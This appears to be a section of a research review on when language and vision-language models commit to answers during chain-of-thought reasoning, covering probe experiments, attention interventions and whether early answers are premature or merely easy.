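In *The Image Still Has a Say* (October 2026), Pan, Xu and Shen estimated how often a model that reads images settles early on a wrong answer. They took multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had got wrong after reasoning and scored the options at five points in each chain of reasoning, from beginning to end. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead at every later point.

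In these errors, the model had generally not settled on the wrong answer before it began reasoning. At that point the correct option was slightly ahead on average, with a probability of 0.285 against 0.268. After a quarter of the chain, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. The differences are small, but they suggest that the first part of the reasoning led the model away from the right answer. Pan and colleagues do not report how often correct answers settle by the midpoint, and the rate may be just as high.

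The researchers could also correct some of the wrong answers without changing the finished reasoning. They shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image while it wrote its final answer. This corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of the errors, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of the correct answers wrong.

### The next word or the final answer

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), Han, Kim and Jeon object to a common reading of probe results as evidence of an early decision, because the probe may only have found the next word. Suppose a model is working out which of five people committed a theft, and its reasoning considers them in turn. Just before it writes "Anna", its internal vector has to contain the information needed to produce that name. If Anna also turns out to be the final answer, a probe may find the answer in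 that vector even if the model has not yet settled on her.

To distinguish the model's final answer from the name it was about to mention, the researchers looked at points where the two differed. They used artificial puzzles with several candidates and chose the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, provided it hadn't yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on the same vectors, one to predict the next name and the other to predict the final answer.

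| Model | Next name | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (chance 0.234) | 0.221 (chance 0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (chance 0.244) | 0.240 (chance 0.192) |

The probes predicted the next name almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on the final answer. In Qwen, the probe could not read the final answer sixteen tokens before the model stated it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy rose to 0.393 four tokens before the answer and 0.857 one token before, then fell. Anyone who tested only the position one token before the answer would have concluded that the model already had its answer.

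A probe can also fail because it is too weak. Han and colleagues tested for this by adding an artificial signal for the final answer to the vectors. The probe's accuracy rose to 0.317 in Qwen even with the signal at a tenth of full strength. The probe would probably have detected a real signal of that strength and type, but the model could represent its answer in a form that this probe can't detect.

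They also tried to find out what the vectors control. In an exploratory test, they replaced the whole vector before one name with the vector from before another. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. A separate attempt to steer the final answer had no effect even when the model was about to write it, so that method had failed, and the researchers draw no causal conclusion.

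The same paper contains a counterexample. When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions in thinking mode, its final answer was easier for a probe to predict than the next option it would mention. The probe for the final answer beat a simple baseline by 62.8 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the next option. Even before the model mentioned any option letter, the final-answer probe beat the baseline by 40.2 points. On questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so the probe wasn't just solving the questions itself.

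The task, the model, the type of probe and the positions all changed, so the researchers don't know why the result reversed. They tried to vary the model and task separately, but the probes for the next name didn't train properly on the puzzles. One obvious difference is that the puzzles require several steps of deduction, while many MMLU questions test recall.

The objection matters most for probes in the middle of a chain, where the model may be about to name an option. It matters less at the end of the prompt, where *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* and Esakkiraja and colleagues placed their probes, because the next word only begins the reasoning. Forced answering avoids the problem because it needs no probe, but a correct forced answer may only mean that one more forward pass was enough to finish the computation.

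### Premature or merely easy

Models often settle on an answer before writing any reasoning when they choose a tool, recall a fact, judge whether behaviour is acceptable or spot an anachronism. They do this much less often in mathematics, multi-step deduction and graduate-level science. Models can often do the first group of tasks well without a chain of thought, so their answers most likely settle early because one forward pass is enough. If so, the reasoning that follows may be wasteful or unfaithful without making the answer worse.

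An early answer is premature only if it is wrong and the same model can get it right by settling on an answer later. The car wash answers are wrong, but thinking mode rarely corrected them, so the model's main problem seems to be missing the point of the question. In the errors about images, the model leaned slightly towards the right answer at first, and more reasoning made things worse.

Yeom and colleagues came closest to meeting both conditions when they delayed only the answer token in diffusion models, and accuracy rose. None of the probing studies includes an equivalent test for ordinary language models. Such a test would have to keep the model from settling on an answer while leaving the rest of its reasoning intact, and current steering methods aren't precise enough for that.
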